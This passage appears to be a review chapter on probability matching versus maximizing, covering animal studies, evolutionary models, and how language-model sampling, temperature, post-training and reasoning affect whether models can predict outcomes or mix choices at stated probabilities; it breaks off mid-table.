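B₁ / B₂ = (p₁ / p₂) × (B₁ / B₂)

If the animal uses both options, this can hold only when p₁ and p₂ are equal. When they differ, the law can hold only if the animal always chooses the same option. Always choosing the better option is maximizing, but always choosing the worse one also satisfies the equation.

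Probability matching violates the matching law, which says that an option's share of choices equals its share of rewards. In 100 choices at 70–30 odds, a probability matcher gets about 49 rewards from 70 choices of the better option and about 9 from 30 choices of the worse one. The better option therefore receives 70 percent of the choices but supplies 84 percent of the rewards. An animal that kept shifting toward the option with the higher return per choice would end up always choosing the better one, because its return doesn't fall as it is chosen more often.

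Following the matching law doesn't always maximize reward, either. *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?* describes a task in which the reward depends on both the present choice and the previous one. A chooser who ignores past choices earns an average of 0.25 per choice by following the matching law, but could earn 0.45 by choosing each option with the best fixed probability.

### Skinner's superstitious pigeons

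Animals can also act as if their behavior produced rewards when it doesn't. In *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948), B. F. Skinner put eight hungry pigeons in cages where food appeared at regular intervals regardless of what they did. Six developed distinctive habits. One turned counterclockwise around the cage, another thrust its head into an upper corner, and two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums.

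Skinner thought that the food strengthened whatever each bird happened to be doing when it arrived. The bird was then more likely to be doing the same thing at the next delivery, which strengthened the action again. He compared this to human superstitions, such as a bowler twisting an arm after releasing the ball.

John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment in 1971 and recorded what their pigeons did throughout the intervals between feedings. Early in an interval, the birds did various things, such as turning or walking about. As the next feeding approached, nearly all of them pecked at or near the wall with the food opening. If accidental rewards had shaped this behavior, different birds should have done different things just before food arrived. Early in training, other actions had coincided with food more often than pecking had, but pecking replaced them, which is the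 reverse of what Skinner's account predicts.

Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the pecking was a natural response to expecting food, and that the earlier movements filled time when food was unlikely. Their detailed records make this more convincing than Skinner's explanation, at least for the behavior just before feeding. Skinner's experiment is also quite different from pattern search in random outcomes, because the food came on a regular schedule and the supposed mistake was about what caused it.

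### When spreading choices is optimal

In the coin game, a player's expected score changes linearly with the share of heads predictions, so the best share is 0 or 100 percent. A mixture can be strictly better only if the relationship is nonlinear. It is nonlinear when food stays in place until an animal collects it, because each visit reduces what the animal will find on its next visit to the same place.

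When the odds can change, it can also make sense to try the worse option, because it may have become the better one. In *Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff*, monkeys chose between two options, one giving more juice than the other, and the reward sizes swapped after 7 to 17 trials. The monkeys took about three to six trials to adjust, and never settled entirely on the option with the larger reward. If the odds are fixed, checking the other option is no longer useful once the player knows which is better.

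#### Competition for a limited resource

Spreading out can also help when animals share what they find. Imagine 100 equally strong ducks at a pond where one person throws in 70 pieces of bread a minute and another throws in 30. If the ducks divide evenly, those at the richer spot get 1.4 pieces each a minute and the others get 0.6. Ducks keep moving to the richer spot until 70 are there and 30 are at the other. At that point, each duck gets one piece a minute. Biologists call this an *ideal free distribution*, meaning a division in which no animal can gain by moving.

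The ducks match as a group, but no individual duck has to, since each can spend the whole day in one place. The result assumes that the ducks can move freely, know how much food there is and share it equally. A duck alone at the pond would do best to stay at the richer spot.

Alpern and Broom (2026), in *Competitive Search with a Faulty Satnav (GPS)*, apply similar reasoning to a race. Several searchers start at a junction where one road leads to a treasure. They all see the same navigation signal, which points to the correct road with probability p. Each follows it with probability q and otherwise picks another road at random. Those who arrive first split the treasure equally, and if nobody finds it, everyone returns to the junction and tries again with the same signal.

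With a very large number of searchers, n, someone almost certainly finds the treasure on the first try. A searcher who follows the signal with probability r, while everyone else follows it with probability q, can expect a payoff of about

(1/n) × [p × r/q + (1−p) × (1−r)/(1−q)]

Suppose the signal is right 70 percent of the time and 90 percent of the n searchers follow it. Following it is then worth 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78, in units of 1/n of the treasure, because so many people share the treasure when the signal is right. Ignoring it is worth 0.3/0.1, or 3. Searchers therefore do better by ignoring the signal until only 70 percent follow it. Both choices are then worth the same, and the share of searchers following the signal equals the probability that it is right.

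With fewer searchers, trust is higher than the signal's reliability, so the searchers overmatch. For five searchers and four roads, signals that are right 50, 67 and 75 percent of the time get 53, 70 and 78 percent trust. For two searchers and two roads, the formula gives 77 percent trust in a signal that is right 70 percent of the time. As the number of searchers grows, they approach exact matching.

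The result depends on everyone seeing the same signal and having to share the prize. A lone searcher with one chance to find the treasure should always follow a signal that beats a random guess. If the searcher can return and try again but can't remember which roads have failed, always following a wrong signal would mean never arriving. Under an earlier formula by Alpern, if there are two roads and the signal has a 70 percent chance of being right, this searcher should follow it about 60 percent of the time, which is randomizing but not matching. Randomizing helps because the signal repeats the same error, and that reason doesn't apply to the coin game, where each toss is new.

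#### Shared risk across a lineage

Brennan and Lo derive matching from natural selection without assuming competition for food. In their example, every individual chooses action *a* or action *b* once in its life. In 60 percent of generations, *a* produces three offspring and *b* produces none. In the other 40 percent, *b* produces three and *a* produces none. The same action succeeds for everyone in a given generation, and offspring inherit their parent's tendency to choose *a*.

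An individual that always chooses *a* has 1.8 expected offspring, compared with 1.56 for one that chooses *a* 60 percent of the time. But a population that always chooses *a* dies out the first time *b* is the successful action, which has a more than 99 percent chance of happening within ten generations.

If a share f of a large population chooses a, the population grows by a factor of 3f in generations when a succeeds and 3(1−f) when b does. Growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so the long-run rate depends on the average logarithm of these factors:

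log 3 + 0.6 log f + 0.4 log(1−f)

Long-run growth is highest when 0.6/f = 0.4/(1−f), which gives f = 0.6. The matching population grows by about 53 percent per generation in the long run, while one that chooses *a* 90 percent of the time grows by only 12 percent.

Selection favors exact matching only when all individuals share the same random draw and those that choose wrong leave no offspring. If each individual faces a separate draw, Brennan and Lo find that selection favors maximizing, because some members of a large population will always succeed.

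Overmatching is best when outcomes are shared only some of the time. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the model to copies of an AI agent, where only copies that take the rewarded action reproduce. If one action succeeds 80 percent of the time and all copies always share the same outcome, the best share of copies choosing it is 80 percent. That share rises to 88 percent if they share an outcome in half of the generations, and to 97 percent if they share one in a tenth. Matching also stops being best if failure is less severe. The whole lineage should choose the usually successful action if copies that choose it when it fails still leave at least a fifth as many descendants as successful copies.

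The same mathematics applies to a gambler who divides a stake between two outcomes and reinvests the winnings. Under the Kelly criterion, a rule for maximizing long-run growth, the gambler should put 60 percent of the stake on an outcome with a 60 percent chance, even when betting alone. But this gambler bets on both outcomes at once, and each result multiplies everything won so far. A player in the coin game makes one prediction at a time and earns a point for each correct one, so a wrong guess doesn't erase earlier points.

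Animals could still have evolved a tendency to match, which they carry into games where it doesn't help them. Saldana and colleagues doubt that this accounts for human matching. On its own, the theory doesn't explain why baboons and young children maximize more than adults do, or why adults maximize more when a third option appears.

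## How a language model turns a probability into a choice

A language model can guess heads 70 percent of the time without having a reason to vary its guesses, because the software that runs it usually picks each token at random. A person who guesses this way has some reason, such as a quota to fill or a pattern to follow.

### From scores to an answer

Suppose a user describes the 70 percent coin to a model and asks for a one-word prediction. The model computes a score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the score for "heads" is 0.85 higher than the score for "tails", "heads" is about 2.3 times as likely. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" are about 0.7 and 0.3.

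The software then draws one token. *Temperature*, written T, is a setting that divides every score z before the softmax:

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

For two tokens with probabilities p and 1−p at temperature 1, this becomes

P(heads) = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1−p)^(1/T))

If a model gives heads a probability of 0.7 and tails 0.3, sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and divides by the sum of the results. At temperature 0.5 the exponent is 2, so the probability of heads becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 0.84. At temperature 2 the exponent is one half, so it becomes 0.837 / (0.837 + 0.548), or about 0.60. The formula is undefined at temperature 0, so the software takes the token with the highest score.

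| Temperature | Heads predicted (%) | Correct (%) | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | Maximizing |
| 0.25 | 97 | 69 | Overmatching |
| 0.5 | 84 | 64 | Overmatching |
| 1 | 70 | 58 | Matching |
| 2 | 60 | 54 | Between matching and guessing evenly |

The model's scores are the same in every row, so someone who saw only the predictions could mistake a software setting for a strategy.

Other settings, such as *top-P*, have similar effects. Top-P removes unlikely tokens before the draw by keeping the most probable tokens, in order, until their combined probability reaches the chosen value. In an example from Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters*, tokens A, B and C have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a top-P of 0.5 rules out C. With the coin, a top-P of 0.7 or less would rule out "tails", so the model would maximize even at temperature 1.

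Finally, the experimenter's program *parses* the reply to decide which answer the text expresses. "Heads", "heads" and "It will land on heads" are different strings but the same prediction, so the probability of predicting heads is the sum of the probabilities of all such replies. A word can also take more than one token. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that some models split "tails" into two tokens, so the word's probability is the product of the two token probabilities.

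Temperature acts on tokens rather than answers, so lowering it can favor the less likely answer. Suppose a model gives the token "heads" a probability of 0.25, "Heads" 0.25, "H" 0.20 and "tails" 0.30. At temperature 1, it predicts heads 70 percent of the time. At temperature 0.5, the share falls to 65 percent, and at temperature 0 the model always predicts tails, because "tails" is the most likely token.

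### Why training on text can produce matching

During its first stage of training, a model receives a penalty for each token of text, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the training text contains many reports of tosses of the same coin, and 70 percent of them report heads. If the model gives heads a probability of q, its average penalty is

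−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1−q)

If an outcome occurs 70% of the time and a model gives it probability q, the average log penalty is −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1−q). This is smallest when 0.7/q = 0.3/(1−q), so the best q is 0.7. The penalty is 0.61 at that point and 0.76 when q is 0.9, and it grows without limit as q approaches 1. The same mathematics applies to Brennan and Lo's evolving populations.

Training moves the model's probability toward the frequency in the text, and sampling at temperature 1 turns that probability into a frequency of choices. The result is a form of probability matching called independent mixing, although nothing in the process compares different strategies.

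A model can also learn the odds of an unfamiliar coin from the prompt. Gupta and colleagues gave small open models a series of coin tosses and measured the probability the models assigned to each outcome of the next toss. After three tosses, the probabilities were noticeably closer to the coin's true odds, but they still didn't match them after a hundred. When the odds changed halfway through a series, a running estimate that gradually discounted older tosses fitted the models' probabilities better than one that weighted all tosses equally. After many tosses, this discounting is equivalent to the rule that Otto, Markman and Taylor fitted to their students, with some extra weight on the latest outcome. If such a model were sampled at temperature 1, it would predict each outcome roughly as often as that outcome had recently occurred.

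Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, found a similar link in ordinary question answering. They drew 50 answers to each question at temperature 1 and grouped those with the same meaning. For nearly all *base models*, which have had only the first stage of training, the most common answer's share of the samples was a good guide to its accuracy when the models answered directly. When that answer made up 70 percent of the samples, for example, it was right about 70 percent of the time. This held even for models with fewer than a billion parameters.

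Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation is that training removes easy mistakes. If answers that the model gives with 70 percent probability were right only 60 percent of the time, it could reduce its penalty by giving them slightly less probability. To do so, it must be able to tell how likely it is to give each answer before it starts writing. They proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such improvement is left, but they assume that training finds the easy improvements. The result also holds only on average over many questions, so it doesn't guarantee the right frequency for any one coin.

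### Biases toward words and positions

Text doesn't accurately reflect how often things occur. People seldom mention that a banana is yellow, so language models tend to describe bananas as green. Models' probabilities also don't perfectly match what people write. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared models from the Pythia family with people completing the same sentences. The models' probabilities correlated well with how often people chose each word, but were often too high or too low.

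Gupta and colleagues gave language models 50 prompts such as "I flipped a coin and it landed on", and every model favored heads. Base models gave heads a probability of roughly 60 to 80 percent regardless of the odds stated in the prompt. A base model that chose heads 70 percent of the time for a coin with a 70 percent chance of heads might therefore have done the same for a coin with a 30 percent chance.

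Experimenters often replace the words with letters, but models can favor particular letters or positions too. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes sensitivity to the order of options as a known weakness of models that judge answers. One remedy is to swap the labels between prompts. In the coin experiments in *BayesBench* (2026), A meant heads and B meant tails in some prompts, and the reverse in others.

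Swapping labels reveals a bias but doesn't remove it. Suppose a model correctly puts the odds of heads at 7 to 3 for the 70 percent coin, but a bias toward the letter A triples the odds of whichever outcome A stands for. At temperature 1, it predicts heads 87.5 percent of the time when A means heads and 43.75 percent of the time when B does. The average is about 66 percent, which looks like slightly imperfect matching. At temperature 0, the model always answers A and the average is 50 percent, much as Gemma 4's tendency to choose the first action averaged out in Foster's game.

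### Post-training

In its simplest form, training for preferred or correct answers favors putting all the probability on the response with the highest reward, although developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. This training doesn't reward a model for reproducing frequencies.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base version and a version trained on example answers were fairly well calibrated. A third version, trained further on pairs of better and worse answers, was much less so. Across their experiments, post-trained models were usually overconfident, meaning that the share of the most common answer exceeded its accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) likewise cites evidence that well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident after reinforcement learning.

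In the coin game, this overconfidence can improve the model's accuracy. If post-training increased the difference between the scores for "heads" and "tails" from 0.85 to 4, the model would predict heads 98 percent of the time at temperature 1, which is close to maximizing. Raising the temperature to 2 would reduce that only to 88 percent. But the extra concentration helps only if the model favors the right answer, and it may make the wording of the prompt matter more. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that rewording a question accounted for a larger share of the variation in answers from the chat version of Llama 2 than from its base version.

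A model can be almost deterministic at each step and still produce varied output. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to write a list of hundreds of numbers in which 2 should appear 70 percent of the time and 1, 3 and 4 should each appear 10 percent of the time. Some models, including Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3, gave nearly all the probability to one number at each step, though not always the same one. Others, such as Mistral Small, stayed much closer to the target probabilities throughout. The two groups differed much less in the overall share of each number in their lists. Sampling could have added little variety in the first group, so most of the variety must have come from changes in the preferred number as the list grew.

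Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, tested for determinism in another way. They told a model how many of ten tosses had landed heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100. They then simulated ten new tosses, using the predicted proportion as the chance of heads, and repeated the process with the new count. A model that always predicts the proportion it was shown, such as 70 out of 100 after 7 out of 10, eventually gets stuck at all heads or all tails. If it starts from seven heads, 70 percent of runs end in all heads. If the model instead draws each prediction from stable beliefs about coins, it should reach the same mix of predictions wherever it starts.

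At temperature 1, GPT-4o mini's results depended on the starting count much as the deterministic rule predicts, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did not. All these models are old. When Cui and Yu asked them about life expectancy instead, none of their results depended on the starting point. So a temperature of 1 doesn't ensure that choices vary, and a model that chooses almost deterministically in one task may not do so in another.

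### Reasoning before the answer

Many current models write a *reasoning trace*, a passage of intermediate text, before they answer. If the trace concludes that heads is more likely and that the best plan is to predict it every time, "heads" is almost certain by the time the model reaches the answer. The overall probability of predicting heads is then an average over all the traces the model might have written:

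P(heads) = Σ P(trace) × P(heads | trace)

Suppose a model picks heads in 90 percent of its reasoning traces and in the other 10 percent reasons that tails is due. It predicts heads 90 percent of the time, but in every reply, the probability of "heads" when it writes the answer is close to 1 or close to 0. Temperature still affects the tokens of the trace, but the formula for two tokens no longer gives temperature's effect on the choice.

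Reasoning before answering doesn't always concentrate a model's answers. In Nakkiran and colleagues' tests on math problems, base models became underconfident when they reasoned first. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but made up a much smaller share of the samples than its accuracy would justify. The explanation that training calibrates models through easy improvements also fails here, because a model usually can't predict its answer to a hard problem before working through it.

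Reasoning also limits what outsiders can measure. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must leave out temperature, top-P and requests for token probabilities whenever reasoning is on, and they can't turn it off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* also tells developers to leave out the sampling settings. These models always reason too, and they reject requests in which the developer has written the beginning of the answer, a common way to make a model answer immediately. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* warns that the software ignores a custom temperature for that model, so an experimenter who sets it to 0 could report a result for a temperature the model never used.

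### Three meanings of an output probability

Even without these complications, whether 70 percent is the right share of heads depends on what the user wants. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, distinguish three things users may want from a model: an estimate of how often a piece of text would occur, a report of how likely an event is, and the best response to a request.

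Suppose again that a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, but people are more likely to write about a flip when it lands heads, so 80 percent of written accounts report heads. The three aims require different outputs.

| Aim | Prompt | Ideal output |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating text | "I tossed the coin and it landed on" | "Heads" in 80 percent of replies |
| Reporting an event's probability | "What is the chance of heads?" | "70 percent" in every reply |
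| Giving the best response | "Predict the next toss to earn a point" | "Heads" in every reply |

A model that answered the third prompt with "heads" 70 percent of the time would be probability matching. That rate would be somewhat too low for the first prompt.

The right probabilities also depend on whether the speaker in the text knows the result. If a witness saw the toss and always reports it accurately, a model completing the witness's sentence should write "heads" 70 percent of the time. If the speaker has to guess and wants to be right, the model should write "heads" every time. So a model trained only on text could in principle learn to maximize from text written by people who maximize.

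But many people don't maximize, as Wagner and Abend acknowledge in a footnote. In the cups game described earlier, people who got no hint chose the more likely cup an average of 7.9 times out of ten. A model that perfectly predicted these guesses, without knowing who was guessing, would choose that cup 79 percent of the time. It would overmatch by imitating people, even though its probabilities would accurately predict the text.

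Wagner and Abend argue that researchers shouldn't treat the probability that a model generates an answer as the model's confidence in that answer. This is sound advice for models meant to give the best answer, but it is too strong for base models, whose answer frequencies often track accuracy, according to Nakkiran and colleagues.

### What an experiment must control

A test for probability matching needs a prompt that makes the aim clear. "Heads or tails?" could be a request to predict a toss or to simulate one. Telling the model that each correct prediction earns a point removes most of the ambiguity. Asking for the chance of heads in a separate conversation helps show whether a poor choice comes from a wrong estimate or was made despite a correct one.

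Where the software allows it, the experimenter should record token probabilities as well as replies. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), for example, compares the probabilities of H and T at the first token of the answer in its coin task. This is much more precise than counting a few dozen replies, but with a reasoning model it would miss the variation between reasoning traces. The experimenter should also state how replies are parsed, including how refusals and other unclear answers are handled. If a model predicts heads in 56 replies out of 100, predicts tails in 24 and declines to guess in 20, dropping the refusals raises the share of heads from 56 to 70 percent.

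The experimenter should vary the labels and their order, and examine the results for each version separately before averaging them. Reports should also state the temperature, any cutoff such as top-p, and whether the model reasoned before answering.

Changing the temperature can help show where matching comes from. If a model predicts heads 70 percent of the time because it samples a one-token answer, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 should raise the share to about 84 percent. If the model is following a rule, such as repeating the last outcome, each choice is already nearly certain and the share should hardly change. For models with a fixed temperature, experimenters have to collect many complete replies and check whether the choices depend on earlier outcomes.

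## Predicting random outcomes and choosing with stated probabilities

Researchers have given language models two kinds of task: predicting random outcomes and choosing with stated probabilities. If a coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, a model asked to predict the next toss should answer "heads" in every conversation, but a model asked to answer "heads" with probability 70 percent and "tails" otherwise should answer "tails" in about 30 percent of conversations.

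### Predicting from a record of past outcomes

Zaroukian, in *Exploring Cognitive Biases in LLM Predictions*, gave the prediction task to GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, in November 2024. Each prompt described either a coin of unknown fairness or a bag of black and white balls, and listed or totaled 100 past outcomes, 70 of one kind and 30 of the other. In half of the conversations the model predicted only the next outcome, and in the other half the next ten in a single reply. The model received no feedback in any of the 320 conversations.

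In the 160 conversations where the model made one prediction, it almost always chose the more common outcome. If it had matched probabilities by drawing each prediction independently at random, it would have chosen the rarer outcome about 48 times. When it made ten predictions, it chose the more common outcome only 81 percent of the time for the coin and 84 percent for the balls. A player who predicts at those rates can expect to be right about 62 and 64 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a player who always predicts the more common outcome.

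The difference resembles what James and Koehler found in people, who often matched over ten rolls of one die but rarely over ten different games. GPT-4o mini may have been composing a series that looked right as a whole. The prompt is consistent with this, since it mentioned no points and only asked for the next ten flips. We also can't tell from the averages whether most replies contained about eight heads or some contained ten and others six. Zaroukian concluded that the model was neither clearly matching nor clearly maximizing.

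The model's miscounting makes the result harder to interpret. When the prompt listed all 100 outcomes, the model usually began by summarizing them, and its summaries were wrong. One tally had 62 black balls and 48 white ones, a total of 110. If the model based its predictions on an estimate closer to one half, they exceeded that estimate by more than they exceeded 70 percent.

Accurate counting matters less to a maximizer than to a matcher, since any estimate above 50 percent leads to the same best prediction. It matters more when the task is to predict a total, as in Cui and Yu's experiment described earlier. GPT-4o mini mostly projected the observed share, which was a sensible forecast in that task and not probability matching. Over repeated rounds, the forecasts of Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead settled around 50 heads in 100 tosses, which suggests that these models adjusted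 the observed share toward that of a fair coin. GPT-4o ended up forecasting all heads from every starting point because it avoided forecasting zero heads.

A full list of past outcomes also lets a model look for patterns in their order. In *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences*, Bigelow, Lubana and colleagues (2023) gave a GPT-3.5 model sequences that repeated a short pattern, such as heads, tails, tails. When the prompt contained only a few repetitions, the model continued with a random-looking mixture. With more repetitions, it switched abruptly to continuing the pattern. This was correct because the pattern was real, but it shows that even an early model could base its next output on the order of past outcomes.

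All these models are old, so the results say little about how current ones would predict.

### Choosing once with stated probabilities

Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Failure to Mix*, asked models to answer "1" with a stated probability and "0" otherwise. They made 100 separate requests for each probability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, told to answer "1" 45 percent of the time, gave that answer in 2 of 100 replies. As the stated probability passed 50 percent, its answers changed from almost always "0" to almost always "1". Seven other models showed the same jump. Raising Gemini's temperature to 2, the maximum, made almost no difference.

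At exactly 50 percent, the models' answers depended on their other preferences. For example, Gemini chose "sun" over "moon" in 98 percent of replies. But when Yang and Zhang reduced the probability of "sun" to 49 percent, Gemini chose "moon" every time.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) reports similar behavior in GPT-4o. When asked to answer A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent, the model answered A in all 200 calls. With the probabilities swapped, it answered B in all 200.

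Raising the temperature doesn't help because the model's scores for the two answers are too far apart. A 70–30 mixture at temperature 1 needs a score difference of about 0.85. The model's difference was 6.5 without the instruction to mix and 14.75 with it, so asking for a mixture made its output less random. With the instruction, even at temperature 2, the maximum OpenAI allowed, the model would answer B only about once in 1,600 calls. Getting B 30 percent of the time would take a temperature of about 17.

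Some later models vary their answers more. In a similar test by Jang and colleagues, GPT-5.4's most common answer to the 70–30 request made up 77 percent of its replies. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-5.4 gave its most common answer, 73, in 11 percent of replies, while GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. But GPT-5.4 was still off by about 20 percentage points when asked to match a fair coin's 50 percent, so its 70–30 result doesn't show that it can match stated probabilities in general.

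Foster tested six newer models, three of them commercial (Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash) and three that anyone can download (Gemma 4, Qwen3.8 and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning). Foster asked each model to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter otherwise, with no prize and no opponent. The nine probabilities were 1, 10, 25, 33, 50, 67, 75, 90 and 99 percent. Foster balanced the letters and their order across 12 versions of the prompt and started a new conversation for every choice.

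When the probabilities were unequal and the models reasoned first, they almost never chose the less likely letter. Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen never did. Luna chose it in 6 of 960 replies, compared with about 166 if it had followed the instruction exactly, and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840, compared with about 666. The commercial models in this experiment aren't their developers' strongest, but the result was consistent across five developers, so it is unlikely to be specific to one product.

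### Reasoning before the choice

Reasoning made Qwen's choices more deterministic. When it answered immediately at temperature 1, it chose the less likely letter in 15 percent of replies where the letters had unequal probabilities, close to the correct 17 percent. Its average error across the nine probabilities was 9 percentage points. When it reasoned first, it never chose the less likely letter, and its average error rose to 18 points.

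Nemotron's immediate answers instead favored the letter whose probability the instruction stated first, choosing it in 56 percent of replies even when its probability was 1 percent. Reasoning mostly corrected this bias, but Nemotron then chose the likelier letter almost every time. Reasoning hardly changed Gemma's choices, because when answering immediately it already chose the likelier letter in all 23,040 replies with unequal probabilities, across several temperatures.

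A model can write out a correct method for random choice and still fail, because it also has to produce the random number. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to think of a number between 0 and 1 and use it to pick an answer. For the 70–30 request, any number below 0.7 meant A. The model applied this rule correctly in all 200 replies, but its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so it always answered A.

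Foster found signs of the same behavior by searching the reasoning traces for phrases that report an imagined result, such as the roll of a die. About 65 percent of Gemma's traces and 82 percent of Nemotron's contained such a phrase, and 88 percent of Nemotron's contained a statement that the model couldn't produce a random outcome. A keyword search can't show that these passages determined the choice. Even if they did, imagining a die roll only helps if the imagined results vary in the right proportions.

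### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Jang and colleagues also asked models to describe the distributions from which they couldn't sample. GPT-4o either wrote a list of 20 example answers or stated the probability of each answer. To score both tasks, they used the *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change for the results to match the target. For a target distribution P and an observed distribution Q, it is

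½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|

where the sum runs over all possible answers x. Always answering A when the target is 70–30 gives a distance of 0.30. Across five targets, GPT-4o's average distance was 0.52 when it gave one answer per call and 0.03 with either form of description. Showing the model its past errors, giving it examples and telling it to reason step by step never brought the average for single answers below 0.43.

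For a given target, GPT-4o put the answers in almost the same order in every list. It was therefore composing a sequence with the right proportions, and the accurate lists don't show that it could make 20 independent draws. When the list contained only one answer, the model failed again.

#### Comparisons across post-training stages

To find the cause of the failure, Jang and colleagues compared models before and after post-training. The table gives the average distance for single answers over five targets (a fair coin, a 70–30 choice and three distributions over five numbers).

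| Model | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.24 | 0.44 |

A model that always gave a single most likely answer would score 0.54 on these targets, so post-trained Qwen had lost essentially all of its variation. The base models were also inaccurate, especially on the uneven distributions over five numbers. One clear exception to the general trend was the 70–30 choice, where post-training improved Llama's distance from 0.15 to 0.02.

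OLMo 2's developers released the model after each stage of post-training. Its distance rose from 0.24 to 0.32 after training on example answers, to 0.41 after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.44 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Most of the increase therefore came before reinforcement learning of this kind, which Yang and Zhang had suggested probably caused or amplified the failure. But each stage started from the previous stage's model, so the smaller final increase doesn't show how much harm reinforcement learning would do on its own.

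Further training does not always cause the problem. A version of Qwen2.5 with extensive further training on code, but no instruction tuning, scored 0.17, slightly better than the original base model.

Different prompts could explain part of the gap in the table, since the base models saw three worked examples and the post-trained ones used an ordinary chat format. To test this, Jang and colleagues kept the prompt fixed and added varying amounts of the change that post-training had made to a model's weights. As they added more of the change to Qwen, the distance rose steadily from 0.20 to 0.46, and adding 125 percent of it raised the distance to 0.52. This is good evidence that post-training itself makes these small models worse at mixing, though it doesn't identify which examples or rewards are responsible.

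The failure matters when researchers use models to simulate survey respondents. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o descriptions of people and asked it questions from American opinion polls. For 57 of 100 person-question pairs, it gave the same answer in all 50 calls. Asking the model directly how the population would answer reduced the average distance from the real results from 0.46 to 0.22. If each simulated person must answer separately, randomly changing the wording and the order of the options reduces the distance to 0.36.

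### When earlier choices are visible

A model that can see its earlier choices can get closer to the right overall share by offsetting them with later ones. Van Koevering and Kleinberg (2024), in *Heads, Tails, and AI Fails*, asked several older models to flip a coin. In 660 single flips at temperatures up to 1, Llama 3 always answered heads. When the models wrote sequences of 20 flips, heads and tails were much more even, but the correction was visible in their order. At higher temperatures, most models switched sides about five times in every eight flips, compared with an average of 3.5 for a fair coin. People trying to produce random sequences also switch too often, but less so than these models.

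The alternation made the sequences easy to predict. At low temperatures GPT-4 often wrote heads, tails, heads, tails throughout, and Llama 3 began 97 percent of its sequences with heads, tails, heads, heads. Raising the temperature weakened these patterns but did not remove them. Changing the format turned Llama 3's bias toward alternation into a bias toward repetition. It normally switched between heads and tails on 65 percent of flips, but on only 38 percent when it wrote them as letters without spaces.

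Bigelow and colleagues found a similar tendency when the coin wasn't fair. GPT-3.5 wrote sequences of 50 flips whose average share of tails roughly followed the stated probability. But the share varied too little from one sequence to the next, and long runs were too rare. A simple formula reproduced part of this behavior. If p is the stated probability of tails and m is the share of tails in the last five flips, the probability that the next flip is tails is

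2p − m

with results below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. For a coin that should land tails 70 percent of the time, five tails in a row reduce the probability of another to 40 percent. If only three of the last five flips were tails, it is 80 percent. The formula keeps the average near its target by making each flip depend on earlier ones.

Yang and Zhang found that this correction began with the second choice. They asked models to give two answers in one reply, each with a stated probability of being "1". When that probability was 49 percent, the models nearly always answered "0" and then "1". When asked for ten answers with a probability of 15 percent, most models usually gave exactly one "1", which independent draws would do in only about 35 percent of replies.

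In Foster's version, the prompt listed the model's earlier choices before each of ten decisions. With a target of 50 percent, five of the six models chose the named letter between 49 and 55 percent of the time. They did so by switching letters between 80 and 99 percent of the time, so anyone who knew the last choice could usually predict the next. Nemotron switched only 41 percent of the time and still chose the named letter 65 percent of the time.

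When the probabilities were unequal, the commercial models and Nemotron still chose the likelier letter almost every time. Gemma and Qwen kept the share of each letter within a sequence close to its stated probability. With a target of one third, Gemma chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, and Qwen did so in 41. Independent draws would produce exactly three in about 12 of the 48. Both models almost never began a sequence with the less likely letter, which is why they didn't mix the two letters in separate conversations, where every choice is the first.

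### Using an external random number

Foster then told the models that they could request a random number between 0 and 1. The tool returned only the number, leaving the models to decide whether and how to use it. In the task with stated probabilities, four of the six models requested a number for every decision, and the other two did so for more than 99 percent of decisions. The models usually chose the named letter if the number was below its stated probability.

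The table shows the average error across the nine probabilities, in percentage points. All models reasoned before answering. The last column shows the error that random variation would produce even if a model followed the probabilities exactly. This error is lower for the downloadable models because Foster collected more of their replies.

| Model | Without tool | With tool | Exact mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
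| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
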